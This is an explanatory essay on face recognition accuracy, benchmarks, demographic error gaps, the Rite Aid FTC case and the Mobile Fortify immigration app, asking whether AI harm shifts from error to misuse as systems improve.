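# When AI systems improve, does harm shift from error to misuse? Face recognition as a precedent

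## What face recognition does and how it can harm

Face recognition software compares pictures of faces and estimates whether they show the same person. People use it to unlock phones and pass through border gates, shops use it to watch for shoplifters, and police use it to identify unknown people. Early critics of police use mostly objected that the systems misidentified people, especially Black people and women. The systems then improved a great deal, police used them more, and some governments relaxed limits whose stated reason was that the systems were unreliable. If other kinds of AI follow the same course, objections based on error will weaken as the technology improves, and more of the remaining harm will come from systems that work accurately.

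### From picture to match

A face recognition system finds the face in a picture and aligns it. A neural network then converts the face into a template, a list of numbers meant to capture what distinguishes one person from another regardless of lighting or angle. The software compares two templates, computes a similarity score, and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. In *Face Recognition* (2026), a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Patrick Grother treats the threshold as a policy choice made by the system's owner.

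The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes training as showing the network pairs of images and adjusting its parameters, usually tens of millions of numbers, so that two pictures of one person score higher and pictures of two people score lower. The network learns a general way of describing faces, so it can match people whose pictures it never saw in training. The score is not the probability that two pictures match, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). One developer's scale runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 300 to 10,000, and the same threshold can mean something different in the next version of the same product.

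A phone or a passport gate makes a one-to-one check, comparing the face in front of it with a single claimed identity. Police mostly need a one-to-many search, which compares one face with every face in a stored gallery (called a watchlist if it holds people whom somebody is seeking). Searching is harder because the software has to give a low score to everyone in the gallery except the right person. If a search is N separate comparisons, each with the same small chance f of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − f)^N, which is close to N × f while that product is small. If f is one in a million, about 1 search in 100 produces at least one false match with a gallery of 10,000, and about 63 in 100 do with a gallery of a million. The formula does not fit every product, because some search algorithms adjust their scores to the gallery or skip most of the comparisons.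 NIST notes that some algorithms hold the false alarm rate steady as the gallery grows.

Police use face recognition in two ways. In retrospective use, an investigator searches a gallery using a stored image, such as a frame from a shop's camera. In live use, cameras scan passers-by against a watchlist and the software immediately flags possible matches. Most people who walk past a camera are not on any watchlist, which changes who is affected by mistakes. NIST contrasts aircraft boarding, where nearly every traveller has a true match in the gallery, with a stadium watchlist, where tens of thousands of people pass in a day and almost none has a match. A false positive at boarding mainly affects the airline and the immigration database, while one at the stadium affects a bystander.

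### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a match that the system reports between two different people. A false negative is a true match that it misses. For searches, NIST measures the two with separate sets of pictures. The false negative identification rate, or miss rate, is how often a search for someone who is in the gallery fails to return the right person at or above the threshold. The false positive identification rate, or false alarm rate, is how often a search for someone who is not in the gallery returns anybody at or above the threshold.

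Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate but raises the miss rate. Only a better algorithm or better pictures can lower both at once. A 2018 dispute shows how much the threshold matters. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition software to search for the 535 members of Congress among 25,000 arrest photos, and the software wrongly matched 28 members. The test used the product's default threshold of 80%. Amazon answered that it recommended 99% for police work. The Security Industry Association's *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns* recounts that Amazon later reported no false matches for members of Congress at that setting against 850,000 images. The association, a trade body, calls the original test skewed. The ACLU replied that an untrained user will get the default, which also seems fair. Counting only false matches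 also leaves out how many true matches a 99% threshold would miss.

Police searches have often used no threshold. The system returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, such as eight, whatever their scores. If the person in the picture is not in the gallery, every face on the list is wrong, so such searches have a false alarm rate of 100%, and a human has to rule out the candidates. A false positive in a search is therefore more serious than a miss at a phone's lock screen, where the owner can try again. Grother made this comparison when NIST published its work on demographic differences, as reported in Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*.

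### The benchmark record

Most of what the public knows about the accuracy of face recognition comes from NIST, which runs free tests on secret image collections. Developers who choose to take part submit compiled software. NIST (2020) describes the entries as prototypes from mostly commercial laboratories, so the software a police force buys may differ from what NIST tested.

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Performance of Face Identification Algorithms* (2014), Grother and Ngan compared current one-to-many algorithms with those of 2010 on mugshots, visa photos and poor webcam images from detention centres. By 2018, the main test set in Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* held 26.6 million photos of 12.3 million people. According to the Federation of American Scientists, errors in NIST's tests have roughly halved every two years for decades.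 Grother illustrates the change with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from 2014 gives the pair a score that 48% of pairs of different people would also reach, so the score is worthless as evidence. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 give the pair a score that fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would reach.

Face recognition searches have recently become very accurate. In early 2023 the best algorithm identified 99.88% of faces in a test with 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. By 2025, the best system missed about one true match in 2,000 when searching 1.6 million mugshots at a false alarm rate of 0.3%, which the Federation of American Scientists calls a fivefold improvement since 2020. The Security Industry Association reported in July 2026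 that the top 100 developers' algorithms find the right person 99.74% to 99.94% of the time in galleries of up to 12 million. That range is for searches that give human investigators a list of candidates to look through, so it doesn't measure false alarms. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor, announced on August 13 that it had achieved top results in NIST's newest round, from this summer.

These figures are not strictly comparable. Some use a threshold and some do not, the galleries differ, and NIST (2021) reported that removing unsuitable pictures from its test set, including tattoos of faces and faces on T-shirts, had lowered every algorithm's miss rate. The overall improvement is far too large for that removal to explain, but small differences between years mean little.

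Accuracy depends heavily on the pictures being compared. Mugshots are frontal, well-lit and reasonably sharp. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the system that leads on mugshots misses about one match in 30 when it compares kiosk pictures with visa photos, instead of one in 500, and street cameras provide worse conditions than kiosks. Grother says face search is accurate given a recent leading algorithm, a true match in the database that is not too old, and an unmanipulated picture without serious quality problems. Under those conditions it can be powerful. He put his 2004 portrait into a gallery of 12 million other people, and current algorithms ranked it first when they searched with a picture of him in full profile, and with another taken 17 years after the portrait. Outside those conditions, a bad picture may yield a confident wrong match as well as no match, because tiny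 faces, 32 by 24 pixels in his example, can produce high scores between different people.

### Differences between groups

The best-known evidence of bias in face recognition comes from a study of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found that commercial software of this kind erred on nearly 35% of darker-skinned women in the worst case and far less often on lighter-skinned men. IBM, whose product was among those tested, said its own replication gave 3.5%. The Security Industry Association complains that campaigners and reporters have cited the result ever since as if it measured false matches. The complaint is right, because software that mistakes a woman for a man may still tell two women apart.

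In 2019, NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people. False positive rates often varied across demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often varied by factors below 3. On the better-quality photos, false positive rates were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people. In one-to-many searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, false positives were more common for African American women, though not with every algorithm, and the algorithms whose error rates differed least across groups were also among the most accurate.

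The trade association argues that some visa records, particularly Somali ones, listed one person under several names, so the software was marked wrong when it correctly spotted fraud. This may well have inflated the figures for visa photos. It does not affect the finding about African American women, which came from American mugshots whose labels the association itself vouches for. The association also argues that the rates are tiny in absolute terms. Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites an algorithm with a false match rate of 0.1% for Black women, ten times the rate for white men but still one in a thousand. That is a reasonable defence for unlocking a phone, but in a search the number of false matches grows with the size of the gallery, and so does the gap between groups.

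More recently the association has pointed to mugshot results from June 2026, in which all of the top 100 algorithms score above 99.5% for Black and white men and women, with white men usually the lowest. Those figures compare how many true matches the software finds in each group at the same false match rate, which in effect gives each group its own threshold. NIST points out that a working system usually has one threshold for everybody. The difference between groups then shows up as extra false positives for some of them.

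The latest figures still show a gap in false positives between demographic groups. For one-to-one checks, NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, with a table from March 2025, compares good frontal portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, at a threshold that gives three false matches in 100,000 overall. From these data, the Federation of American Scientists calculates that among the ten best systems the false positive rate for people born in West Africa averaged about 23 times that for people born in Eastern Europe, and the rate for women was about 4.6 times that for men. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the Federation that in practice his firm sees a factor of about 1.5 between racial groups. Unlike Klare's figure, NIST's measurements are independent, but they use country of birth as a proxy for ethnicity and are not based on the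 pictures police use.

NIST's December 2025 figures for searches come from 858,098 visa-style images searched against a gallery of 727,975 border-crossing images. In the worst case that NIST highlights, the false alarm rate for East Asian women is about 200 times the rate for East European women. NIST's threshold gives East European women a false alarm in 0.2% of searches, so the rate for East Asian women is about 40%. The gallery explains part of this gap, because it held more than three times as many East Asian women as East European women and so created more chances of a false match, but a factor of about 60 remains. Another algorithm in the same table keeps every group within three times the East European women's rate, so the buyer's choice of product matters a good deal. Trends also vary by company. Of eight developers with a long record of submissions, the Federation of American Scientists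 found that three (Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing) narrowed all the gaps it checked, SenseTime widened them, and the rest had mixed results.

### A worked example

Suppose police scan 100,000 passers-by against a watchlist. Twenty of them are wanted, and the system detects 80% of those, so it raises 16 true alerts and misses four people. Its false positive rate is 1 in 10,000, so about 10 of the other 99,980 people also set off an alert. Officers therefore have reason to stop 26 people, about 10 of whom are not wanted, even though the system is right about 99.99% of the people who are not wanted. These figures are invented, but false alerts can make up a large share of all alerts whenever very few of the people scanned are wanted.

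Now let the technology improve, and let police respond by using it more.

| | People scanned | False positive rate | Wanted people in the crowd | False alerts | True alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Error rate cut tenfold | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 1 | 16 |
| Ten times the crowd, no more wanted people | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 10 | 16 |
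| Ten times the crowd, ten times the wanted people | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 200 | 10 | 160 |

In both of the last two rows, the number of false alerts is back to 10. Each passer-by faces a tenth of the old risk, but the same number of people are stopped by mistake. Whether police have gained anything depends on whether the wider search reaches wanted people whom the narrower one did not, and accuracy figures alone are not enough to determine that.

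An average rate also hides how errors are distributed between groups. If a tenth of the original crowd belongs to a group whose false positive rate is ten times everyone else's, and the overall rate stays at 1 in 10,000, slightly more than half of the false alerts will be for people in that group.

### Error harm, misuse harm and four claims

The false alerts in the table are a source of error harm, meaning harm that would not have happened if the system's output had been correct. The wrongful arrests that have followed some American searches are error harms, even where careless police work made them worse, because a correct result would not have pointed to the innocent person. The 16 true alerts can also do harm. If the watchlist holds protesters or members of a persecuted minority, a more accurate system finds them more reliably. The Federation of American Scientists mentions China's use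 of face recognition to watch the Uyghur population. This is misuse harm, which comes from what people choose to do with a system that works as intended, whether or not the law allows it. The term also covers lawful policing that some people might defend, so calling something misuse harm does not settle whether the use was wrong.

The idea that face recognition sets a precedent for AI bundles together four claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

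1. Improvement shrinks error harm. The rate of error has plainly fallen on benchmarks, but the claim concerns the number of people harmed, which also depends on picture quality, on how police treat a match, and on how many faces they search.
2. Improvement widens deliberate use. Police use has grown as accuracy has risen. Cheaper cameras, larger galleries or a change in politics could have produced the same growth without any help from accuracy.
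3. Rules justified by unreliability lose force. This concerns reliability-based rules, which limit a system because it makes too many mistakes. A use-based rule limits who may use a system, on whom or for what, and better accuracy gives no direct reason to drop it.
4. General-purpose AI will follow the same path. Models that can write, program and plan are not built for one task with a right answer, as a face matcher is. They also raise the prospect of misalignment harm, from a capable system pursuing something that neither its developer nor its user intended, and nothing in the history of face matching corresponds to that.

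## The case for objecting that AI does not work

Some critics think that debate about AI moves too quickly to what capable systems might do. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argued that many AI products already in use do not work, and that researchers, journalists and governments pay too little attention to this. One of its examples is MIDAS, software that Michigan used to look for unemployment benefit fraud, which falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases. Brian Russell, one of the people it flagged, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. New York's transit authority went ahead with a face recognition programme even though its trial had a reported error rate of 100%.

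Raji and her co-authors give a practical reason for asking first whether a product works. If it does, people have to weigh its benefits against its drawbacks, and they may disagree about how much each matters. If it does not, there are no benefits to weigh and the product should not be on sale. Performance is also often easier to measure than other ethical concerns, so vendors find the criticism harder to dismiss.

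### The functionality assumption

The four authors call the habit of taking performance for granted the functionality assumption, and they find it among critics of AI as well as sellers. Guidelines on AI ethics mostly address bad actors using working products, or ways to get the public to trust AI. Fairness researchers often look for the best trade-off between accuracy and equal treatment, which presumes the system was accurate to begin with. Auditors of hiring software check whether it selects enough people from protected groups, but rarely whether its scores predict job performance.

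Raji and colleagues admit that "working" is hard to define. It could mean that a product suits its intended use, but some intended uses are impossible. It could mean that the product meets the vendor's specification, but the vendor may have specified too little. So they sorted failures instead, into ten kinds in four groups. The table gives one of their cases for each.

| Group | Kind of failure | Example |
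|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Impossible in concept | In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced software to predict criminality from a face |
| | Impossible in practice | Predictive policing needs accurate records of when and where crimes happen, which nobody has |
| Engineering | Design | Voice software looking for cheats labelled 97% of 58,459 UK English tests suspicious, and the Home Office began cancelling visas |
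| | Implementation | Idaho built a formula for disability assistance after throwing out two-thirds of its records as faulty |
| | Missing safety features | A movement that the sensor mistook for a wave could switch off a Nest smoke alarm |
| After deployment | Lack of robustness | Google's search answered a question about what to do during a seizure with a list of things not to do |
| | Deliberate attack | 3D-printed masks may fool face recognition |
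| | Unanticipated use | Las Vegas police used unsuitable pictures in almost half of one year's face searches |
| Communication | Overstated capability | ScaleFactor sold AI bookkeeping that dozens of accountants mostly did by hand |
| | Misrepresented capability | Amazon promoted face recognition to police at thresholds of 80% or 85%, and left advice to raise them in manuals |

The Amazon case weakens the company's defence against the ACLU's test on members of Congress, because at least one of its police customers said it did not know it had to change the default threshold. The Las Vegas case is harder to classify, since it could equally be careless policing. Raji and colleagues count it as a product failure because the designers could have added warnings or made the software reject bad pictures.

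The cases come from a crowd-sourced database of more than 800 incidents. The paper uses the 283, dated 2012 to 2021, in which a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm. This method is good for finding out how AI products fail, but it cannot establish how often they fail because it leaves out every product that worked.

### What the law offers when a product fails

Critics can often use existing law against an AI product that does not work. Raji and colleagues write, "Where AI doesn't work, suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find." If the system is accurate, critics may need a new statute, or may have to bring a difficult case about discrimination or due process.

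Their main example is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency with the broadest remit, which can act against deceptive and unfair practices. To prove deception, the agency has to show that a seller made a materially misleading claim about a product, but not that the seller meant to deceive or that anybody believed the claim. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC could easily bring a deception case against a seller of software for reading criminality from faces, since no version of it could do what the seller claims.

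Other routes are narrower:

- Product liability allows an injured person to sue even if they never bought the product. When the paper appeared, however, no American product liability verdict had ever rested on defective software, partly because courts had not settled whether software is a "product".
- Warranty law gives the buyer back roughly what it paid. That helps a police force that bought a bad system but does nothing for a person whom the system misidentified.
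- Fraud requires proof that the seller knowingly misled the buyer, which is difficult to get.
- Under US discrimination law, a tool that disadvantages one group must at least predict the outcome it is meant to predict, before a court considers whether it is too discriminatory.

All of these take effect after the product is in use. Requiring proof that a product works before it is sold would prevent more harm. Raji and colleagues note that US guidance on AI in medical software strongly emphasizes performance, and that the draft EU AI Act included checks before marketing, but they do not work out a general scheme of this kind for AI.

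### Rite Aid

In December 2023, the FTC used its power over unfair practices against the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid. According to the FTC's announcement, the company used face recognition in hundreds of shops from 2012 to 2020 to catch shoplifters. Software compared customers' faces with a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people the company suspected of wrongdoing. When the software found a match, employees received an alert on their phones, usually without the similarity score. Most entries on the list instructed employees to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

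In its complaint, the FTC (2023) alleged that Rite Aid never tested the accuracy of its face recognition software before using it and never asked its first vendor whether anyone else had tested it. That vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. Many watchlist pictures were blurry or badly lit, and the company trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". Between December 2019 and July 2020, employees recorded thousands of false matches, although they recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts. One watchlist entry set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 shops across the country. Another entry, created in the Bronx, set off more than 1,000 alerts, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles.

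The system's structure explains some of this. False matches increase with the size of the gallery, and any entry could trigger an alert, wherever it was added. A better algorithm would have reduced false alerts, and so would searching only for people enrolled near the shop.

The consequences included a search of an 11-year-old girl. The software also matched a Black customer to a picture that employees described as showing a white woman with blonde hair, and staff called the police on the customer. About 80% of Rite Aid's shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with face recognition were in areas where another group was the largest.

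Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying these allegations, so no court has tested them. Biometric Update's *Rite Aid's proposed biometrics ban would sideline it for 5 years* reported that executives denied wrongdoing and said the company had stopped using the software more than three years earlier.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), which a federal judge signed that February, bars Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops or on its retail websites for five years. It also required the company to delete the photos and videos it had used and any algorithms derived from them. Rite Aid must test any other biometric surveillance it adopts, and any face recognition it uses after the ban ends, before deployment and every year afterwards. The tests must reproduce the conditions of actual use and measure whether error rates differ by race,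 sex, age or disability. Rite Aid may not deploy a system without sound scientific evidence that the system's outputs are likely to be accurate. The order therefore requires one company to provide something close to the proof before use that Raji and colleagues wanted.

Several of the order's duties would apply even if the software never made a mistake. Rite Aid must have a reasonable basis for putting each person on a watchlist. It must investigate complaints, and it generally has to notify people in writing when it enrols them and when it takes harmful action against them. Its risk assessments must consider whether customers can avoid the system without losing access to the shops.

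Alvaro Bedoya, one of the three commissioners who voted for the action, described the order as a baseline for other companies (*Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, 2023). He added that nobody should read it as support for biometric surveillance in shops. He sees a strong argument that some decisions should not be automated at all, and he asked legislators to write such protections into law.

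He had reason to ask legislators instead of relying on the FTC. The agency's case for substantial injury rested on the increased risk of false alerts. If the software had identified former shoplifters correctly, Rite Aid would still have scanned its customers without telling them, mostly in neighbourhoods where white people were not the largest group. But the FTC would have had much less injury to cite.

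Campaigners at the time described the case in terms of fraud. In *FTC bans Rite Aid from using AI facial recognition following abuses* (2023), John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center included Rite Aid among businesses using "snake oil surveillance tools". This seems overstated. Software can match faces, though it cannot detect criminality in them, and the Federation of American Scientists attributes the harm partly to Rite Aid's choice of neighbourhoods, its untrained staff and its poor photos.

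### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on the seller's hype and adds to it. Raji and colleagues use his argument to explain why even hostile commentators skip the question of whether a product works. He argues that disinformation researchers, for example, accepted technology companies' claims that their recommendation systems could steer what people buy and how they vote, when the systems had little power to do either. The product of Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy notorious for profiling voters, was barely better than chance at assigning people the right personality scores.

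Vinsel also writes of "wishful worries", fears that can come true only if the technology works, or works too well. On this view, such fears help the seller by making the product sound powerful, and they distract from the people its mistakes already harm. Raji and colleagues applied the argument to general-purpose AI. They called the fear that humans will lose control of a highly intelligent system "extremely premature", and they thought that warnings about misinformation from language models paid too little attention to what those models could not do.

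The argument is a useful check on claims about the present, because a warning based on a company's brochure has no more evidence behind it than the brochure. But the argument is a poor guide to the future. In 2014, a warning that police would soon be able to pick one stranger's face out of millions would have been a wishful worry. Leading algorithms now do this routinely with good photographs. Someone who dismissed the worry in 2014 would have been right about the software of the day but wrong about what to prepare for. A warning can also be true even if it agrees with a seller's claims, and critics who object that AI works too well start from that premise.

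### Current versions of the argument

The linguist Emily Bender, who wrote *The AI Con* (2025) with the sociologist Alex Hanna, goes further than Raji and colleagues. Her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) questions whether there is any single thing called AI that could work or fail. She traces the term to a 1950s funding proposal, where it served as a label for a set of unrelated problems, and regards it as a marketing term from the start. Today it covers protein structure prediction, chess programs, translation, face matching and chatbots. She argues that putting them under one name makes them look like a single flexible learner, when each is a separate system built for its own purpose.

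Bender objects that a language model's fluent conversation is weak evidence of thought. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, produced plausible conversation with simple rules, such as swapping "I" for "you" and turning statements into questions. Bender argues that when developers claim a capability such as reasoning, they are extrapolating from performance on a finite set of test questions. Without a theory of how the system gets its answers, they cannot rule out that the model repeatedly outputs likely next words and the people testing it read reasoning into the result.

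The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI and corporate power, made a more economic version of the argument in 2025. It called the benefits of AI "overstated and underproven", and demanded evidence of material benefit that matches the investment, energy and access AI companies want. It also argued that language models will always invent some facts, because they produce statistically likely text, and that these flaws become harder to fix as models get larger and more general. The institute accepted that AI can help cancer research, for example through image analysis, but noted that the most successful medical systems are not chatbots or language models.

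### Which parts depend on AI staying poor

The AI Now Institute also claimed that, according to most rigorous research, AI systems in many cases "fail profoundly at even basic tasks". It cited only Raji and colleagues, who chose cases in which something had gone wrong. Those cases end in 2021, before the chatbots that the institute mainly criticises came into wide use, so they are not evidence about most AI systems, especially those of 2025. Raji and colleagues also cite *Gender Shades* as evidence that face recognition fails on darker-skinned women, but that study tested software that guesses gender.

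Results from 2026 make it hard to defend the broad claim that AI does not work. Face matching on good photographs is now very accurate, and language models write working software and solve difficult mathematics problems, although they still make things up. Bender's explanation also fits some of these successes badly. People may read meaning into a chatbot's conversation, as they did with ELIZA, but a program passes or fails its tests however people interpret it. She could still reply that a correct program does not prove reasoning. That may be so, but software that helps a hacker steal money harms the victim whether or not it reasons.

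This side's better reply is that a high benchmark score does not prove benefit in use. In 2018, Microsoft announced that its machine translation from Chinese to English was as accurate as human translators. Outside researchers found that it did not match human translators when they evaluated whole documents or compared it with experts. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted Epic's tool for predicting sepsis before an outside evaluation found that it was poorly calibrated for other hospitals. Counts of successes have a similar weakness. The Federation of American Scientists reports that New York police made 2,878 arrests through face recognition in their first five years of using it. This is good evidence that the software helps police find people, but it does not show how many searches produced a wrong lead or how many of the people arrested detectives would have found anyway.

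The demand that sellers or deployers prove that a system works, under the conditions in which people will use it, therefore does not depend on AI staying poor. A good system can meet it, and the duty to test remains useful as accuracy improves because new cameras, a larger watchlist or a different population can make an old test irrelevant. The objection to impossible tasks also still holds as AI improves, where the data have no link to the thing predicted. Bender warns that a model which beats chance on a badly constructed dataset can make such a task look legitimate. Predictive policing is less clear, because its problem is bad crime records, which might improve in some places.

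A ban that rests on a technology's failures is more fragile than one that rests on other grounds. A rule that requires proof of efficacy permits any system that scores above a set level of accuracy, so it keeps out fewer systems as the technology improves. Raji and colleagues describe functionality as a "necessary first step", and their legal tools are strongest for people whom a system gets wrong. Those tools would do little for a person correctly recognised from a watchlist.

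## The case for objecting that AI works too well

A person whom police correctly pick out of a crowd can still object to the search. Critics who start from that case use a thought experiment, the perfect-system test, in which they imagine that the system never makes a mistake and see which objections are left. Any objection that remains does not depend on accuracy. Many of these critics also think it is a poor strategy for opponents to lead with accuracy, because that argument fails once the system improves.

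The Tenth Amendment Center, a libertarian group that opposes the growth of federal power, makes the strategic point most directly. It expects the software to improve, and asks how campaigners who relied on inaccuracy will then resist its spread. It still treats the errors as a real problem, especially since police surveillance falls most heavily on minorities. Its own objection is that police could track anyone in real time without suspicion or a warrant, and that federal agencies, which help pay for the equipment, would share the results.

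### Harms that grow with accuracy

The philosopher Evan Selinger and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog (2020) call for a complete ban on police use of face recognition in *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology*. They think face recognition is more dangerous than fingerprinting because a camera can capture faces from far away, in groups and without anyone's cooperation, and because hiding your face looks more suspicious than covering your hands. Governments also already hold the pictures. At the time, the FBI could search about 640 million photographs but had only 145 million fingerprint records. They conclude that problems would remain at 100% accuracy, and that an accurate system might be more dangerous because people in power would want to use it more often.

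Some of the harm they describe can occur without an arrest. If people expect police to identify everyone at a protest or a place of worship, some will stay away. The evidence for this effect is limited. Selinger and Hartzog cite reports that police used face recognition to find and arrest people who had protested over the death of Freddie Gray in police custody. These reports give reason to expect police to use the software on protesters, but they don't show how many other people stayed at home.

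Hartzog's later article, *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, connects these harms through the idea of obscurity, roughly the protection people get from being hard to identify among strangers. Accurate matching removes that protection. He also argues that harmless uses of face recognition make the harmful ones seem normal, so he rejects anything short of a ban.

An article in The Conversation about Australia's plans argues, more philosophically, that you are free only if other people cannot interfere with you, not just if they probably won't. On this view, a government that can follow everyone has reduced everyone's freedom, even if it never abuses the power. This objection passes the perfect-system test because it doesn't depend on anyone making a mistake or behaving badly. Taken literally, though, it would also be an objection to the power to arrest people.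 The argument needs some distinction between powers that courts or voters can check and powers that they cannot.

The same article accepts that searching CCTV footage for a suspect can be useful, and objects mainly to real-time scanning that links many sources of data. Selinger and Hartzog would ban both. So critics who agree that accuracy is not the main issue can still want quite different rules.

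### Objections to measuring faces at all

Luke Stark (2019) argues in *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI* that face recognition, like plutonium, is toxic because of its structure. He thinks governments should ban it for almost all purposes, with a possible exception for strictly controlled devices that help blind people recognise others. He objects that the technology attaches numbers to faces, and that administrators and scientists have used such numbers for centuries to sort people into races and rank them. In his view, the software would remain "irredeemably discriminatory" even if it mapped every face perfectly. He also thinks its benefits are small, because other ways of confirming identity work just as well.

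Nina da Hora (2026) makes a similar argument in *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*. Face recognition software typically reduces 12,544 pixels of a face to a template of 512 numbers, and an institution treats a score computed from those numbers as the person's identity. Da Hora sees the harm in this substitution, so she does not think equal accuracy for all groups would remove it. She warns that improvement can entrench the technology, because claims of better accuracy help institutions justify using it more widely. When supporters cite cases such as finding missing children, she replies that they are using the exceptional case to justify a permanent system that runs on whole populations.

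The claim that measuring faces is itself discriminatory is hard to accept. Matching software estimates whether two pictures show the same person, and does not need to assign anyone a race. Some of Stark's examples, including *Gender Shades* and a photo filter that lightened people's skin, concern other kinds of software. Da Hora replies that a system can reproduce racial inequality without using racial labels. The measured evidence she gives is a higher rate of false positives among people of African descent. That is an objection about error, so better software could weaken it.

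Her most vivid example also involves an error. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a false match. When he told them that he was not the man in the picture, an officer answered that the computer said he was. A perfect system would not have matched him. Her complaint that people have no way to contest a result is stronger because it also applies to accurate matches, since the software may correctly identify someone who should not be on the watchlist.

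### Who gains from better recognition

Nabil Hassein (2017), in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, objected to efforts to make face recognition work better on Black faces. Hassein, a software developer who wants to abolish police and prisons, sympathised with people whose faces the software could not detect. But police would control the systems that mattered most, and he expected them to use better recognition against Black people. He thought being harder to recognise might even give Black people a temporary advantage.

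Collecting the data can be harmful too. The AI Now Institute describes how people gathering face scans approached Black homeless people in Los Angeles and Atlanta and paid them with $5 gift cards. It connects this with "predatory inclusion", Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor's term for including people in a programme that hurts them more than it helps them. Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum made a broader complaint in an essay calling solving bias a "seductive diversion". According to cApStAn's *Is solving bias in artificial intelligence distracting us from the real issues*, they ask whether anyone should build these systems at all and who gets to decide, and they insist that the public must be able to stop them.

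Hassein's argument depends on which errors a system makes. A miss may protect someone police are looking for, while a false positive puts an innocent person under suspicion. In NIST's 2019 tests, demographic groups differed much more in false positives than in misses, so an unreliable system gives Black people less cover than he hoped and exposes them to more false accusations. Fixing it helps people police would have stopped by mistake, but may hurt people they would otherwise have failed to find.

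Hassein also suggested that campaigners demand a ban on police use of "such unreliable surveillance technologies". This is the mistake the Tenth Amendment Center warns about, because the improvement he opposed would remove the stated reason for the ban.

### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify, a phone app that US immigration officers now carry, shows how these objections overlap. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) runs the app, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers also use it. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees both agencies, lists May 2025 as the start of use in its inventory of AI systems, according to FedScoop.

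An officer can use the app to photograph a person's face or documents and scan their fingerprints without contact. It sends these to CBP, whose systems search government records and return possible matches with biographical details, according to La Nación's *El nuevo método del ICE para identificar migrantes*. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* classes the app as high-impact and lists its purpose as confirming identities in the field when officers have little information. Just Futures Law (2026), an advocacy group, says the records returned can include immigration judges' decisions and deportation orders.

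According to The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology*, officials say that officers have used the app more than 100,000 times, and that it has sped up arrests and reduced detentions of people with legal status. If true, that is a real benefit, and a more accurate app would provide more of it. But the claim comes from the agencies themselves, and DHS has acknowledged that ICE "did not train, test, or evaluate" the app's AI models, according to MeriTalk.

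The best-documented error happened during an immigration raid in Oregon in 2025. Officers scanned a detained woman with ICE's face recognition app, which gave two different names, both wrong. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* bases its account on testimony from a CBP official. According to Dnews' *Πώς η ICE συλλαμβάνει κόσμο με αναγνώριση προσώπου στο κινητό*, a Greek news report, Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU argues that officers are using the app in exactly the conditions that produce the most false matches. Officers often make quick scans, in poor light, of people who are moving away.

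How much damage an error does depends on how officers treat the result. DHS says officers must confirm a match with other information and may not use it as the sole or main basis for enforcement. But ICE has called the app's results a "definitive" determination of immigration status. In a letter, EPIC and other groups (2025) called this reckless and pointed out that it conflicts with DHS's most recent known policy.

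Even if the app never matched a face to the wrong person, it could still mislead officers, because the records it relies on may be wrong. Dnews reports that federal courts have found some of the databases too inaccurate to support arrest warrants. The table therefore separates perfect face matching from perfect matching with perfect records.

| Objection | Perfect matching | Perfect matching and records |
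|---|---|---|
| The app gives the wrong name | Falls away | Falls away |
| The app finds the right person, but the file on their status is wrong | Remains | Falls away |
| Officers arrest people without a warrant or other legal grounds | Remains | Remains |
| People cannot refuse a scan | Remains | Remains |
| Officers could identify people at a protest | Remains, and probably grows | Remains, and probably grows |
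| Each scan tells the agency where a person was | Remains | Remains |

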